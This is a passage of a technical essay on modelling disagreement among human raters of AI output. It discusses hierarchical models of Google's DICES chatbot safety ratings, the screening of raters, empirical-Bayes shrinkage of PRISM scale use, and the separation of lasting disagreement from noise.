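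Separating the rater-by-task term from noise generally requires more than one judgement from each rater on each task. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) analyses one score per combination of conditions and notes that the most specific interaction can't be distinguished from residual error. *Skewed Score* (2025) includes a separate term for each grader and item. It uses an invented dataset in which two AI models answer each of four questions 25 times, so every grader scores 50 answers per question. In the extreme case of raters A and B, one choice per task would still produce a pattern across a large group of raters, because those who were cautious about medicine would tend to be relaxed about fiction. If the terms are independent from one task to the next, single choices produce no such pattern.

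Repeated judgements also give a simple estimate of lasting disagreement. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) subtract the rate at which people contradict their own earlier choice from the rate at which two different people disagree. The difference is half the variance of people's average responses, with the two choices coded as 1 and −1. On a medical pair, two people drawn at random from the group disagree 50% of the time, but the same person changes answer only 32% of the time, so lasting differences account for the other 18 percentage points. If everyone were undecided, both rates would be 50% and the gap would be zero. The developer has to calculate this for each pair or task, because a rater's overall share of safe choices would hide the disagreement again.

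Reward models that account for differences between users often don't account for the task. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) gives each user the population's weights plus a personal deviation, with a penalty that pulls the deviations towards zero. The paper compares this with an earlier method that estimates non-negative weights for each user without separating out a shared part. On the Community Alignment dataset, the earlier method matched 99.5% of the choices used in training but only 61% of held-out choices. The new method matched 72.5% of the training choices and 67% of the held-out ones, so the stronger regularisation improved predictions of held-out choices.

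The personal deviations contributed nothing to this improvement, since setting them all to zero changed the accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Removing the penalty on them didn't help, nor did restricting the test to users with at least 200 comparisons. The deviations didn't help on PRISM either. But the method could find strong differences. After the researchers planted two opposed groups in the PRISM data, personal weights predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for shared weights.

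These results are evidence against large differences that persist across all of a user's requests, at least in the form this method can represent. They are weaker evidence against differences like those between raters A and B. The model has no separate term for the combination of user and task, so it could detect such differences only if its numerical representation of each request and answer happened to combine the subject with the level of caution. Eldagla and colleagues say their results don't rule out weaker preferences or ones encoded differently.

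The distinction between the terms affects what a developer needs to record. If everyone is strict about medicine and relaxed about fiction, a single reward model can learn this from the requests, much as it learned to separate Anthropic's two kinds of data. If rater A wants more caution about medicine and rater B wants more in fiction, a single reward model would weight safety and helpfulness equally on both tasks, and so would a personalised model with one set of weights per rater. To learn this difference, the developer needs the rater's identity and the type of request for each comparison.

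## Google's chatbot safety ratings and the differences a model allows

Google collected enough ratings per person to show how the terms in a model affect the disagreement it can detect. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) fitted Bayesian multilevel (hierarchical) models to 101,286 ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations by 252 raters. The ratings cover only safety, so they can't be used to estimate the weights raters put on safety and helpfulness. They do show how much raters differ in what they call unsafe, and how much of that difference a partially pooled model captures.

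In each conversation, a person had tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters judged its last reply on 16 to 24 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. Homan and colleagues combined each rater's answers into one overall rating, which was unsafe if any answer was "unsafe", unsure if the worst answer was "unsure", and safe otherwise. This removed some disagreement before any modelling, because a rater who objected to a celebrity endorsement and one who objected to incitement were given the same overall rating.

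The ratings came from three rounds. In the first two, raters in India and the United States judged the same 990 conversations. In the third, 104 American raters each judged another 350. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) released the data for other researchers in *DICES Dataset*.

### Four kinds of model

The models assume that each rating reflects a score on a continuous scale. The rater answers "safe" if the score falls below one threshold, "unsafe" if it exceeds a higher one, and "unsure" in between. In the fullest model, the score of rater j for conversation i is

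aⱼ + cᵢ + dⱼ + (s + vⱼ)·hᵢ + random error

Here aⱼ is the rater's general strictness, cᵢ is how unsafe the conversation seems to raters overall, and dⱼ is the combined effect of the rater's demographic groups. The severity of harm, as judged by experts, is hᵢ. Its average effect is s, and vⱼ is how far its effect on the rater differs from that average. The model assumes that a, c and v follow normal distributions centred on zero and estimates their spreads, so it partially pools both raters and conversations.

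The simplest model has only a and c. Its estimated standard deviation was 0.85 for raters and 0.89 for conversations, so ratings depended almost as much on who was rating as on the conversation. The paper prints the exponentials of these figures. An average rater had a 17% probability of calling an average conversation unsafe. That probability was 45% for a rater one standard deviation stricter and 4% for a rater one standard deviation more lenient.

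The second model adds the effects of race or ethnicity, gender, age and education. A third model lets the effect of race or ethnicity depend on the other characteristics, and a fourth lets the effect of severity vary between raters. The models that include severity use only the 656 conversations whose severity experts had rated.

Homan and colleagues compared the models by expected log predictive density, which is the sum of the log probabilities a model assigns to ratings left out of the fitting. Values closer to zero are better.

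| Terms in the model | All ratings | Ratings with a severity label |
|---|---|---|
| Rater and conversation only | −56,412 | −35,303 |
| Demographic effects added | −47,374 | −26,554 |
| Demographic interactions added | −47,349 | −26,548 |
| Demographic effects and varying slope for severity | – | −26,514 |
| Demographic interactions and varying slope for severity | – | −26,510 |

The improvement of about 9,000 from adding demographic effects is probably an artefact. A rater's demographic groups are the same in every conversation, so the rater term already covers almost everything they could add to predictions for the same people. The improvement could instead come from missing data, because 44 raters did not report their race or ethnicity. If the software dropped their records, as it does by default, the later models had fewer logarithms to add up.

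Demographic interactions improved the fit by 25 on all ratings, but by only 6 on those with a severity label. Letting severity affect each rater differently improved it by 39 without the interactions and by 38 with them, so individual differences in response to severity helped prediction more than all the interactions together. But a gain of 39 over tens of thousands of ratings raises the probability the model assigns to a typical left-out rating by only about 0.1%. A developer who chose models by predictive accuracy alone might drop the varying slope for severity, even though it describes a real difference between raters.

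### What the varying slope adds

The raters' slopes averaged 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so about 95% of raters had slopes between 0.15 and 0.77. Nearly all raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe if experts considered it more harmful, but some responded about five times as strongly as others. The correlation between strictness and slope was close to zero, so a model that gives each rater only a general level of strictness would miss this difference.

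By a rough calculation, partial pooling moves the estimated strictness of a rater with 350 ratings only about 1% of the way to the mean, but it moves the rater's estimated slope about halfway. The slope moves further because the ratings contain much less information about it and because slopes vary less between raters. The estimates would therefore show nearly all the disagreement in strictness but considerably understate the disagreement in slopes.

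A rater can have a steep slope without caring more about serious harm. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* reanalyses the third round by fitting readable rules to each rater's choices. Some raters had apparently called conversations unsafe because of what the user wrote, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject or asked a follow-up question instead of refusing, a case the instructions did not clearly address. Raters who judge the user's words will look strict. They will probably also have steep slopes, because the experts rated the severity of the whole conversation.

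A shallow slope is also ambiguous, because it depends on whose view of severity the analyst uses as the standard. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, studied ratings of AI-generated images. Higher scores from Latinx and East Asian groups were the least reliable sign of greater severity when the standard came from trained raters following guidelines, but higher scores from Black groups were the least reliable when it came from the rest of the crowd. Mishra and colleagues argue that models with one common scale treat such differences as residual error. Homan and colleagues' model only partly avoids this. Its varying slope lets raters respond more or less strongly to the experts' ordering of harms, but the model has no term for raters who order the harms differently.

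### Race and gender together

Homan and colleagues' main finding is that race or ethnicity had little clear effect alone but strong effects in combination with gender. The table converts the coefficients of their interaction model into approximate probabilities that a rater would call an average first-round conversation unsafe. The figures are for college-educated raters, averaged over age groups.

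| Race or ethnicity | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9% | 13% |
| South Asian | 13% | 34% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |

Among men, the three groups look fairly similar. Among women, the estimates range from 2% to 34%. A model without the interaction would shift the score for gender by the same amount in every group, and would not show that East Asian women were more lenient than East Asian men.

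The evidence is stronger for East Asian women than for South Asian women. On the model's underlying scale, the interaction for East Asian women is −0.77, with a 95% interval from −1.46 to −0.08. For South Asian women it is 0.45, with an interval from −0.14 to 1.04, which includes zero. The paper describes East Asian women as 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. That figure uses only the interaction coefficient, which measures how the gap between women and men differs between East Asian and White raters. Combining all the relevant coefficients gives the drop from 9% to 2% in the table, or about 75%.

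The claim that race or ethnicity alone has little effect is less well supported. In the interaction model, the coefficient for a group applies only to men with a college education rating first-round conversations. In the model without interactions, South Asian raters scored conversations 1.12 higher than White raters with the same other characteristics, Indigenous raters 0.82 higher and East Asian raters 0.64 lower. All three intervals exclude zero, and the South Asian difference is larger than the standard deviation between raters. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran and Homan, 2023) used measures of disagreement instead and also found that some groups differed significantly in their safety ratings of chatbot conversations.

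The difference for South Asian raters also grew sharply in the third round. Homan and colleagues suggest that this reflects greater sensitivity to harm, because that round contained more unsafe conversations. But the first two rounds included raters in India, while the third used only raters in the United States, and the models have no term for country. The South Asian estimates may therefore combine the effects of ethnicity and country.

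Most of the disagreement lay within demographic groups. After Homan and colleagues included all the demographic terms and interactions, the remaining standard deviation in strictness was 0.81, compared with 0.85 in the simplest model. The two models probably used somewhat different sets of raters, but the figures suggest that replacing one average with several group averages would still miss most of the differences between people.

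### One conversation with a large racial gap

Homan and colleagues open with a conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 raters, 61 (59%) called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure. The overall percentage hides a wide gap by race. Among the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the difference.

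A majority vote would label this conversation unsafe, which most Black raters would accept. But if there had been many more White raters, with the same split of views as the White raters here, the vote would not have labeled it unsafe. The averages for each racial group also hide disagreement within the group, because nine White raters called the conversation unsafe and seven Black raters did not.

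The researchers chose this example from a large dataset. If Black and White raters did not differ, a gap this wide would still occur by chance in about 2% of similar conversations, or roughly seven of the 350 in the third round. The conversation's subject makes a real difference plausible, but a single example can't establish it.

None of the published models could represent such a gap. They include a general difference between Black and White raters that can vary with gender, age, education, severity or the collection round, but not with the subject of a conversation. That difference is small. If 36% of White raters call a conversation unsafe, it implies that about 40% of Black raters would. A group version of the rater-by-task term would let the effect of race or ethnicity vary between conversations. Homan and colleagues mention this possibility when they explain their notation, but the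 models they report don't include it.

### Ten Indigenous raters

Ten raters identified as Indigenous, a category that combines American Indian, Alaska Native, Mexican Indigenous, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people. Homan and colleagues estimated that the probability of an Indigenous woman calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones. For White women, it rose by 11 percentage points. Part of this difference comes from the different starting points, because the same change in the underlying score changes a probability more when that probability starts closer to 50%. If White women had also started at 20%, their probability would have risen to about 39%, given the model's estimate of how they respond to severity.

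This estimate depends on how the model treats repeated ratings from the same person. Without a varying slope, the model counts every rating from the ten people as separate evidence about how Indigenous raters respond to severity, even though some of the ten may be unusually responsive as individuals. Adding a varying slope to allow for this made the interval for the group's extra response about 27% wider. The interval still excluded zero, but assuming equal slopes would have made the estimate look more certain than it was.

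Conclusions about the ten raters' education have much weaker support. The paper reports that Indigenous raters with a high-school education or less were "a staggering 3.12 times more likely" than White raters to call content unsafe. But the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, and the estimate depends on dividing ten people into subgroups by education.

The prior also affects these estimates. The model pools individual raters, but it gives each demographic effect its own fixed prior centred on no difference. Some combinations of group and round seem to have had no usable ratings. For South Asian raters in the second round, the estimated interaction is zero with an interval from −3.3 to 3.2, which is what the prior alone would produce. The interval's width also implies a prior with a scale of about 1, much smaller than the 2.5 the paper reports.

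Another approach would pool the groups as well, treating their averages as draws from a common distribution. Suppose the groups' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.2, and raters within each group have a standard deviation of 0.85. Partial pooling would then keep about 72% of the observed difference for the 46 South Asian raters but only 36% for the ten Indigenous raters. This would guard against mistaking the views of a few unusual people for those of their group, but it could also hide truly distinctive views, as with the small minority in the constructed example.

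### Screening out raters who disagree

Before fitting any models, Homan and colleagues removed 31 raters as unreliable. They looked for people who repeatedly gave the same answer, took an unusually short or long time, or disagreed with other raters unusually often. They checked the suspicious records by hand before deciding whom to remove.

There is a good case for some screening, because the model treats careless ratings as evidence about the rater. A person who clicks "safe" 350 times without reading gets a very low strictness estimate and a flat slope. Timing and identical answers can help identify such raters. Aroyo and colleagues found a median of 120 seconds per conversation and checked how often each rater took less than a half, a third or a quarter of that time.

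When a study is about disagreement, a rater's disagreement with the majority is a much less reliable sign of error. On 34% of the third-round conversations, the crowd's majority label differed from the safety experts' label. In most of these cases, the experts considered the conversation unsafe and the crowd considered it safe. A rater who always agreed with the experts would therefore have contradicted the majority on about a third of the conversations. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need better ways to distinguish sincere disagreement from error.

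Screening can also narrow the spread that the model later estimates. It removed 31 of the original 283 raters, or 11%. In the worst case, all 31 were careful raters with the most extreme levels of strictness, and removing them would have cut the standard deviation between raters by about 23%. The manual check makes this unlikely, but a hierarchical model can't recover disagreement from people whose ratings are missing.

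In the third round, the researchers excluded 14 of 61 men but only five of 62 women, judging by the published totals before and after screening. They excluded six of 29 Black raters, five of 30 White raters and none of the 22 Latine raters. These figures don't show that anyone was wrongly excluded, since the men may have been more careless. But the estimated differences between women and men depend partly on the screening.

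The released data still include the excluded raters, so Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) could test common automatic filters on the third round in *Balancing Quality and Variation*. They ranked all 123 raters by three measures of reliability and checked whether the lowest-ranked were among the 19 the original researchers had excluded. The most accurate filters removed only 2% to 4% of raters. As the filters removed more people, the average ratings moved away from those of the raters the original researchers had kept. The CrowdTruth method, which scores raters by their agreement with others, was especially likely to reduce the variety of opinions.

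The test may even have favoured filters based on agreement, because disagreement had helped to identify some of the 19. Most of the excluded raters answered in much the same pattern as everyone else. Those who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time, whereas many filters are designed to detect random answers. About 60% of third-round ratings were "safe", so someone who always clicks "safe" may agree with other raters more often than a careful rater with unusually strict standards does.

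*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) proposes judging each rater's reliability against the rater's own demographic group. Its Bayesian model estimates a separate correct label for each group and treats members' departures from that label as errors. In simulated data where 20% of raters belonged to a minority that sometimes disagreed with the majority, the model's reliability estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values. The correlation was 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes one correct label for everybody.

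This protects minorities the analyst has identified, but not people who disagree with their own group. For the lynching conversation, the correct label for Black raters would presumably be "unsafe", and the model would count the seven other answers from that group as errors. Most of the variation in strictness is within demographic groups, so such cases would be common in these data.

A safer approach is to exclude raters only on evidence that doesn't depend on their opinions, such as impossibly fast responses, and then fit the model both with and without the doubtful cases. If the estimated spread hardly changes, the screening matters little. Asking raters for their reasons also helps. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes a later dataset of safety ratings for AI-generated images that includes raters' written comments. A comment that points to something specific in the image is good evidence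 that an unusual rating was not careless.

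## Shrinking each rater's use of the scale in the PRISM data

Raters who agree about which answer is better can still give different scores on a long scale. One person might give a good answer 95 and a poor one 75, while another gives them 60 and 20. These raters differ in scale use, meaning the level and spread of their scores, but may have the same objective weights. In *PEBS* (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), Arnav Raj applies partial pooling to scale use. Empirical Bayes methods estimate the group's distribution from the data and use it as the prior for each individual.

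### Scores from 1,500 people

Raj's main test uses the PRISM dataset. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. Each person stated what mattered to them in an AI system, then wrote their own requests, usually in six conversations, with two about anything, two about their values and two about a controversial subject. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening request, and the person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the rating as a score from 1 to 100, which the person couldn't see. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, and the person scored two more answers at each turn. The dataset contains 68,371 scored answers.

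Unlike a simple choice, a slider records how strongly someone prefers one answer to another. But Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that slider scores are less comparable between people than rankings, and that the harder task of scoring adds noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* identifies 44 cases in which a PRISM participant scored the same answer to the same request at least 15 points apart. One participant scored the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100. These cases were chosen for their inconsistency, so they don't show how large the typical error is, but they suggest that a handful of scores is weak evidence of how a person uses the scale.

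### A slope and an offset for each rater

Raj begins with complete pooling, training one reward model on PRISM comparisons without the raters' identities. The next step fits a straight line to each rater's scores:

score = α × reward + β + error

The slope, α, is the number of points by which the rater's score rises when the reward rises by one. The offset, β, is the score the rater would give to an answer with a reward of zero. (This β is unrelated to the β that measured consistency in the logistic model.) The last step moves each rater's slope and offset towards the group averages. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

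τ²/(τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance of the true values between raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. To find τ², Raj takes the variance of the separate estimates and subtracts the average V, so that noise doesn't count as disagreement. If the result is negative, Raj sets τ² to zero, which gives complete pooling.

For PRISM, τ² is 115.7 for offsets and 26.2 for slopes, and the errors have a standard deviation of 23.5 points. Suppose Ana has scored 20 answers. The group's average offset is 60 and its average slope is 12, but the line fitted to Ana's scores has an offset of 80 and a slope of 4. She seems to rate generously and use a narrow part of the scale. For her offset, V is 23.5²/20, or 27.6, so the weight on her own estimate is 115.7/(115.7 + 27.6), or 0.81. Her shrunken offset is 60 + 0.81 × 20, or about 76.

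For the slope, V also depends on how much the rewards vary among the answers she scored. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, V is again 27.6, but the weight is only 26.2/(26.2 + 27.6), or 0.49, because raters differ less in their slopes. Her shrunken slope is about 8. The table lists the weights for other numbers of scores, from the fewest to the most that any rater gave in Raj's analysis.

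| Answers scored | Weight on the rater's own offset | Weight on the rater's own slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 56% | 22% |
| 20 | 81% | 49% |
| 50 | 91% | 70% |
| 144 | 97% | 87% |

As in the Dirichlet model, this shrinkage treats the group average like extra observations. The average counts as about five extra scores for a rater's offset and about 21 for a rater's slope.

### What shrinkage added

Raj tested the method on 1,394 raters with at least six scores each, repeatedly holding back a fifth of the scores and predicting them from the rest. The table gives the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores.

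| Calibration | Error in points | Change from common calibration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One common slope and offset | 25.52 | – |
| Separate fit for each rater | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| Shrunken fit for each rater | 23.33 | −8.6% |

Shrinkage beat the common calibration by 2.19 points and separate fits beat it by 1.79, so pooling added 0.40 points. That gain was small, but shrinkage predicted scores better than separate fits for 77.3% of raters.

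Most of the gain came from shrinking the offsets. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The gain from offsets remained even when Raj shuffled the reward scores, because knowing that someone generally gives high scores helps predict their next one, whatever the answer contains. Only the gain from slopes depended on the reward model's ability to tell good answers from bad.

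An offset may also measure more than a rater's generosity. PRISM participants wrote their own requests, so they mostly scored different answers. The reward model learned from comparisons, with a penalty that kept rewards centred near zero. It therefore had little information about whether all the answers to one request were worse than all the answers to another. A participant who asked about subjects the models refused to discuss could have a low offset without being a harsh judge.

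Raj's stricter tests are consistent with this. When the method had to predict scores from a conversation it had not seen, the gain fell from 8.58% to 5.88%. In the same test, P-GenRM, a rival method that groups users around learned prototypes, reduced the error by 8.13%. P-GenRM also uses more computation for each prediction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grouping, but it does give some reason to try several centres instead of one.

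Shrinkage did better than the common calibration once each rater had given about five scores, while separate fits needed about 20. With three scores per rater, shrinkage did worse than the common calibration, probably because a line through three points is too unstable even after shrinkage. Raj recommends using the common calibration until a rater has given five scores.

### The failed forecast for MultiPref

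Raj also derived a formula that uses data from a short pilot study to predict the gain from shrinkage. For offsets, the expected reduction in mean squared error is τ² multiplied by the shrinkage weight, τ²/(τ² + V), averaged over raters. A similar term covers the slopes. The formula predicted a gain of 8.43% for PRISM, and the observed gain was 8.58%. It was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four datasets with numerical ratings, including the PluriHarms ratings of harmful requests.

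The method failed on MultiPref, a dataset of preference ratings on a five-point scale. The predicted gain was 17.96%, but the actual gain was 0.47%. Raj attributes this to the assumption that errors and differences between raters are normally distributed, which fits data with a few ordered categories badly. Raj suggests, among other remedies, a beta-binomial model, which is the Dirichlet-multinomial model with two categories. Another option would be the threshold model that Homan and colleagues used for "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe". With either model, a developer should check the gain on held-back judgements, because the estimated variances alone did not show that the method would fail.

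### Who gains and who loses

Compared with the common calibration, shrinkage reduced the error for 1,002 raters (71.9%) and increased it for 392 (28.1%). Most of the 392 were probably ordinary raters whose few scores happened to look unusual. Raj instead presents the increases as the usual drawback of shrinkage, which works well on average but is wrong for the rare rater who is truly extreme. But the common calibration treats an extreme rater as average, so moving even part of the way towards that rater's own scores should reduce the error.

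Raj's variances support this reading. For offsets alone, with 20 answers scored per rater, shrinkage should do worse than the common calibration for raters whose true offset is within about four points of the average, or 31% of raters if offsets follow a normal distribution. It should do worse than a separate fit for those more than 16 points from the average, or about 13%. A comparison with the common calibration doesn't reveal that shrinkage does worse for this second group.

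Estimates for raters with few scores move furthest towards the average. If a rater's true offset is 30 points above the average, the expected estimate is 17 points above it after six scores and 27 after 50. Raj warns that raters with few scores may come disproportionately from under-represented groups, and recommends an audit of minority raters whenever a decision depends on the rare extremes. To measure how much pooling distorts the estimates, such an audit would have to compare shrunken and separate fits for raters far from the average. For those with very few scores, neither fit is reliable, and the auditor would need to collect more scores.

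An audit based on demographic averages would miss most people with unusual scoring habits. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English explained the fitted slopes and offsets. After correction for multiple tests, only the relation between gender and offset remained significant, and gender explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets. Chen and colleagues found that adding demographics and experience with AI to a model of PRISM scores made its predictions of held-out preferences slightly worse.

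These results are compatible with the differences in Google's safety ratings. Raj's list of characteristics doesn't include ethnicity, which mattered in those ratings. Scale use is also a different outcome from judgements of what is unsafe, so two demographic groups could use the slider in the same way and still disagree about how much risk to accept.

### Why the predicted order never changes

A personal slope and offset can't change which of two answers the model expects a rater to prefer. If α is positive,

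α × r(A) + β > α × r(B) + β

whenever r(A) is greater than r(B), and only then. Raj proves that accuracy on pairs must therefore stay the same, and it did, at 0.6834 under both the common and the shrunken calibration. One rater had a slightly negative shrunken slope, of −0.33, but this did not alter the measured accuracy. Raj points out that the lack of improvement is what the proof requires, so it isn't evidence against the method's account of scale use.

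The method can't represent raters who rank the same answers in opposite orders. Suppose the shared reward model gives the warning about sleeping pills a reward of 0.5 and the tapering schedule −0.5. With the group's offset of 60 and slope of 12, it predicts scores of 66 for the warning and 54 for the schedule. With Ana's shrunken offset and slope, it predicts 80 and 72. Ana actually gives the warning 70 and the schedule 85. Her personal calibration cuts the root-mean-square error over the two answers from 22 points to 12, but the model still predicts that she prefers the warning.

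A personal slope widens or narrows the predicted gap between two answers, as a rater's consistency does in the logistic model. The shared reward fixes the balance between safety and helpfulness, so that balance is the same for everyone. The break-even safety weight for this pair of answers was 0.4, so Ana, with a weight of 0.25, and Ben, with 0.75, prefer different answers, and no two positive slopes can reproduce that disagreement.

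A difference in weights can still make a slope look unusual. Suppose the shared reward gives safety a weight of 0.7, and that safety and helpfulness scores vary equally across the answers with a correlation of −0.5, as they might if many answers trade one for the other. Suppose also that one rater gives safety a weight of 0.2 but converts their own weighted score into points at the same rate as everyone else. The line fitted to this rater's scores will be only about a fifth as steep as the line for a rater who shares the 0.7 weight. An analyst could mistake this rater for someone who barely uses the scale, and shrinkage would then move the slope towards that of people with quite different priorities.

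Raj describes scale use as separate from disagreement about content, but also attributes most of the variation in PRISM slopes to differences in raters' values. The evidence for the second claim is a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.6, which suggests that the differences in slopes are real but doesn't establish whether they come from values or scoring habits. To find out, an analyst could fit separate coefficients for safety and helpfulness and check whether a rater with a shallow slope responds weakly to both or strongly to one.

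Recovering opposite rankings requires at least two features that raters can weigh differently. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* proposes learning such features from many people's judgements, then adapting a reward model to a new person, even one whose preferences are absent from the training data. In its experiments, this method either matched the alternatives or significantly outperformed them, depending on how much disagreement the training data contained.

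### Do PRISM participants rank answers differently?

PRISM participants differ in what they prefer as well as in how they use the scale, so a method that preserves the shared ranking may still lose real differences in preference. Kirk and colleagues estimated that if a person in the representative US sample saw the most popular model alongside three others chosen at random, the popular one would be that person's favourite 45% of the time. Chance would give 25%, so there is a shared ranking, but many people depart from it on any given request.

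Some of these departures may involve safety. The importance people gave to safety did not reliably predict their response to cautious wording. But when Chen and colleagues measured each model's safety by how other participants had perceived it, people who gave safety more importance relative to other qualities scored the models seen as safe relatively higher. The estimated effect was 0.88 points per standard deviation of stated importance (standard error 0.27). That is small, and two random halves of the participants agreed only weakly about which models were safe (correlation 0.35). But a personal slope and offset would miss this kind of difference in weights.

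To predict individual choices, Chen and colleagues gave each participant personal weights on features of the answers, shrunk towards the pooled weights. Unlike Raj's method, this method could reverse a predicted preference. The personal weights slightly improved predictions of the scores but lowered accuracy on held-out pairs by 0.02 percentage points, which is effectively no change. The largest gain from any kind of personal information was 0.13 points, whereas a more flexible pooled model gained 1.11.

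*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation by inviting 530 of the original participants back after two years to talk to four versions of a small Llama model. Participants did not know which version was which. One was trained on everybody's PRISM preferences together. Another was trained on the same preferences with a learned representation of each user, so it could give different people different kinds of answer. The other two were the original model and a version that received a written description of the user.

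| Model | Chosen as best first answer | Average score relative to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with individual preferences | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training accounted for about three quarters of the improvement in scores. Individual preferences added 1.5 points out of 100, a difference that was statistically significant for scores but not for rankings after full conversations. Personalisation therefore seems to add little when each person has given only a few dozen judgements. The results are weaker evidence that people agree about safety, because participants chose their own subjects and the experiment was not designed to include conflict pairs.

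Noise also limits how well any method can do. In *PRISM-X*, participants scored and ranked the same four conversations within minutes, yet their scores and rankings agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time. The overall agreement implies that the scores and rankings put about 78% of pairs in the same order. A reward model that predicts 68% of choices is therefore closer to the practical ceiling than it looks, although opposite preferences could still explain some of the remaining gap.

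### When the size of a score matters

Raj replies to the limit on pair accuracy by arguing that training uses the size of rewards as well as their order. In the Bradley-Terry model, a larger gap between two answers' rewards gives a more confident prediction, so a personal slope changes the predicted probability even though it can't change the predicted winner. If a gap of one unit gives the average rater a 73% chance of choosing the higher-scored answer, Ana, whose slope is two thirds of the average, has a 66% chance. For raters whose choices follow the reward only loosely, the less confident probability is more accurate.

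On held-out pairs, shrinkage improved the Bradley-Terry loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, by 5.7% on average. The typical pair hardly changed. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets, but this is hard to reconcile with the formula. When one rater compares two answers, the same offset applies to both and cancels out:

(α × r(A) + β) − (α × r(B) + β) = α × (r(A) − r(B))

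Only the slope can affect the loss for a pair of answers scored by the same rater. The offsets produced most of the improvement in predicted scores, but they are irrelevant to a reward model trained on such pairs. They matter if a developer compares or averages raw scores from different people. Without them, an answer scored by a generous rater could look better than it is when compared with one scored by a harsh rater.

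The calibration also has a limited effect on a single AI system for all users. Averaging every rater's calibrated reward for an answer gives the average slope times the shared reward, plus the average offset. The answers stay in the same order, and the change of scale has the same effect as changing the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Raj also trained a language model against a reward. Performance collapsed as the model moved away from its starting point, but held up with the shrunken calibration. To attribute that to differences between raters, one would need to compare it with a single rescaling applied to everybody.

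Raj's last experiment uses the corrected reward to relabel pairs of answers, then trains a new language model on the new labels. The proof no longer applies, because both the training data and the resulting model change. On people absent from the training data, accuracy on pairs rose by 8.81 percentage points in a single run for a Llama model, and by an average of 12.90 points over seven runs for a Mistral model.

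These are large gains, but they may have little to do with individual raters. The people in the test had no personal slope or offset, so the models could not have adapted to their scale use. The corrected reward also ranks any two answers scored by the same rater in the same order as the original reward, so relabelling with either would produce the same labels. The improvement could come from replacing inconsistent human choices with the reward model's more consistent ones. An experiment with the original reward would test this.

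If so, the procedure would remove disagreement more thoroughly than shrinkage does. The shared reward has an accuracy of 0.6834, so its ranking differs from about 32% of raters' choices. Relabelling every pair to match that ranking would overwrite all of those choices, including careless clicks and Ana's considered preference for the schedule.

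## The PluriHarms ratings and the separation of disagreement from noise

Partial pooling is worth doing because some of the difference between raters is noise. Shrinking ratings towards the group mean improves the estimate when it corrects a careless click, but hides a real disagreement when it weakens Ana's considered preference for the tapering schedule. A model can treat the two differently only if the data distinguish them, and most datasets don't, because they contain only one judgement per rater on each item.

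### Four parts of a rating

The model of raters and tasks extends to repeated judgements. If raters score requests for harmfulness, the score that rater j gives item i on occasion k is

yᵢⱼₖ = μ + aⱼ + cᵢ + dᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ

where μ is the overall average, and aⱼ and cᵢ are the rater's strictness and the item's harmfulness, as in the model of Google's ratings. The term dᵢⱼ is this rater's lasting reaction to this item, and eᵢⱼₖ is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. If the terms are independent, their variances add up:

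Var(y) = σ²(rater) + σ²(item) + σ²(rater × item) + σ²(repeat)

Rater variance and rater-by-item variance are heterogeneity, while repeat variance is noise. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) divides ratings into the same four parts. It calculates repeat variance from the distance between each rating and that rater's average rating for the item. If raters rate each item only once, each rating is its own average, so the formula gives a repeat variance of zero and counts all noise as lasting disagreement. Many models do the opposite and treat dᵢⱼ as error.

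The choice determines how far a model shrinks a rater's reaction to an item. As with offsets in the PRISM data, the model keeps only the share of variation it attributes to real differences. Suppose the variance left after subtracting the rater and item terms is 600, and Ben scores a request 30 points higher than his general strictness and the item would predict. If 500 of the 600 is lasting disagreement, the model estimates his reaction at 25 points. If only 100 is, the estimate is 5 points. If disagreement and noise are both normally distributed, the two cases fit the data equally well when each rater rates each item only once.

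*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) used a richer design, in which three annotators each rated several language models' emojis for every sentence. The researchers could therefore separate an annotator's reaction to a sentence from a single odd score. Annotators' general rating levels accounted for 29.1% of the variance, their reactions to particular sentences for 22.9%, the sentences themselves for 7.3% and the residual for 32.6%. Without a term for reactions to particular sentences, an analyst might have counted more than half of the variance as noise. The residual may still include an annotator's stable preference for one system's emojis on one sentence.

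### A hundred people and 150 requests

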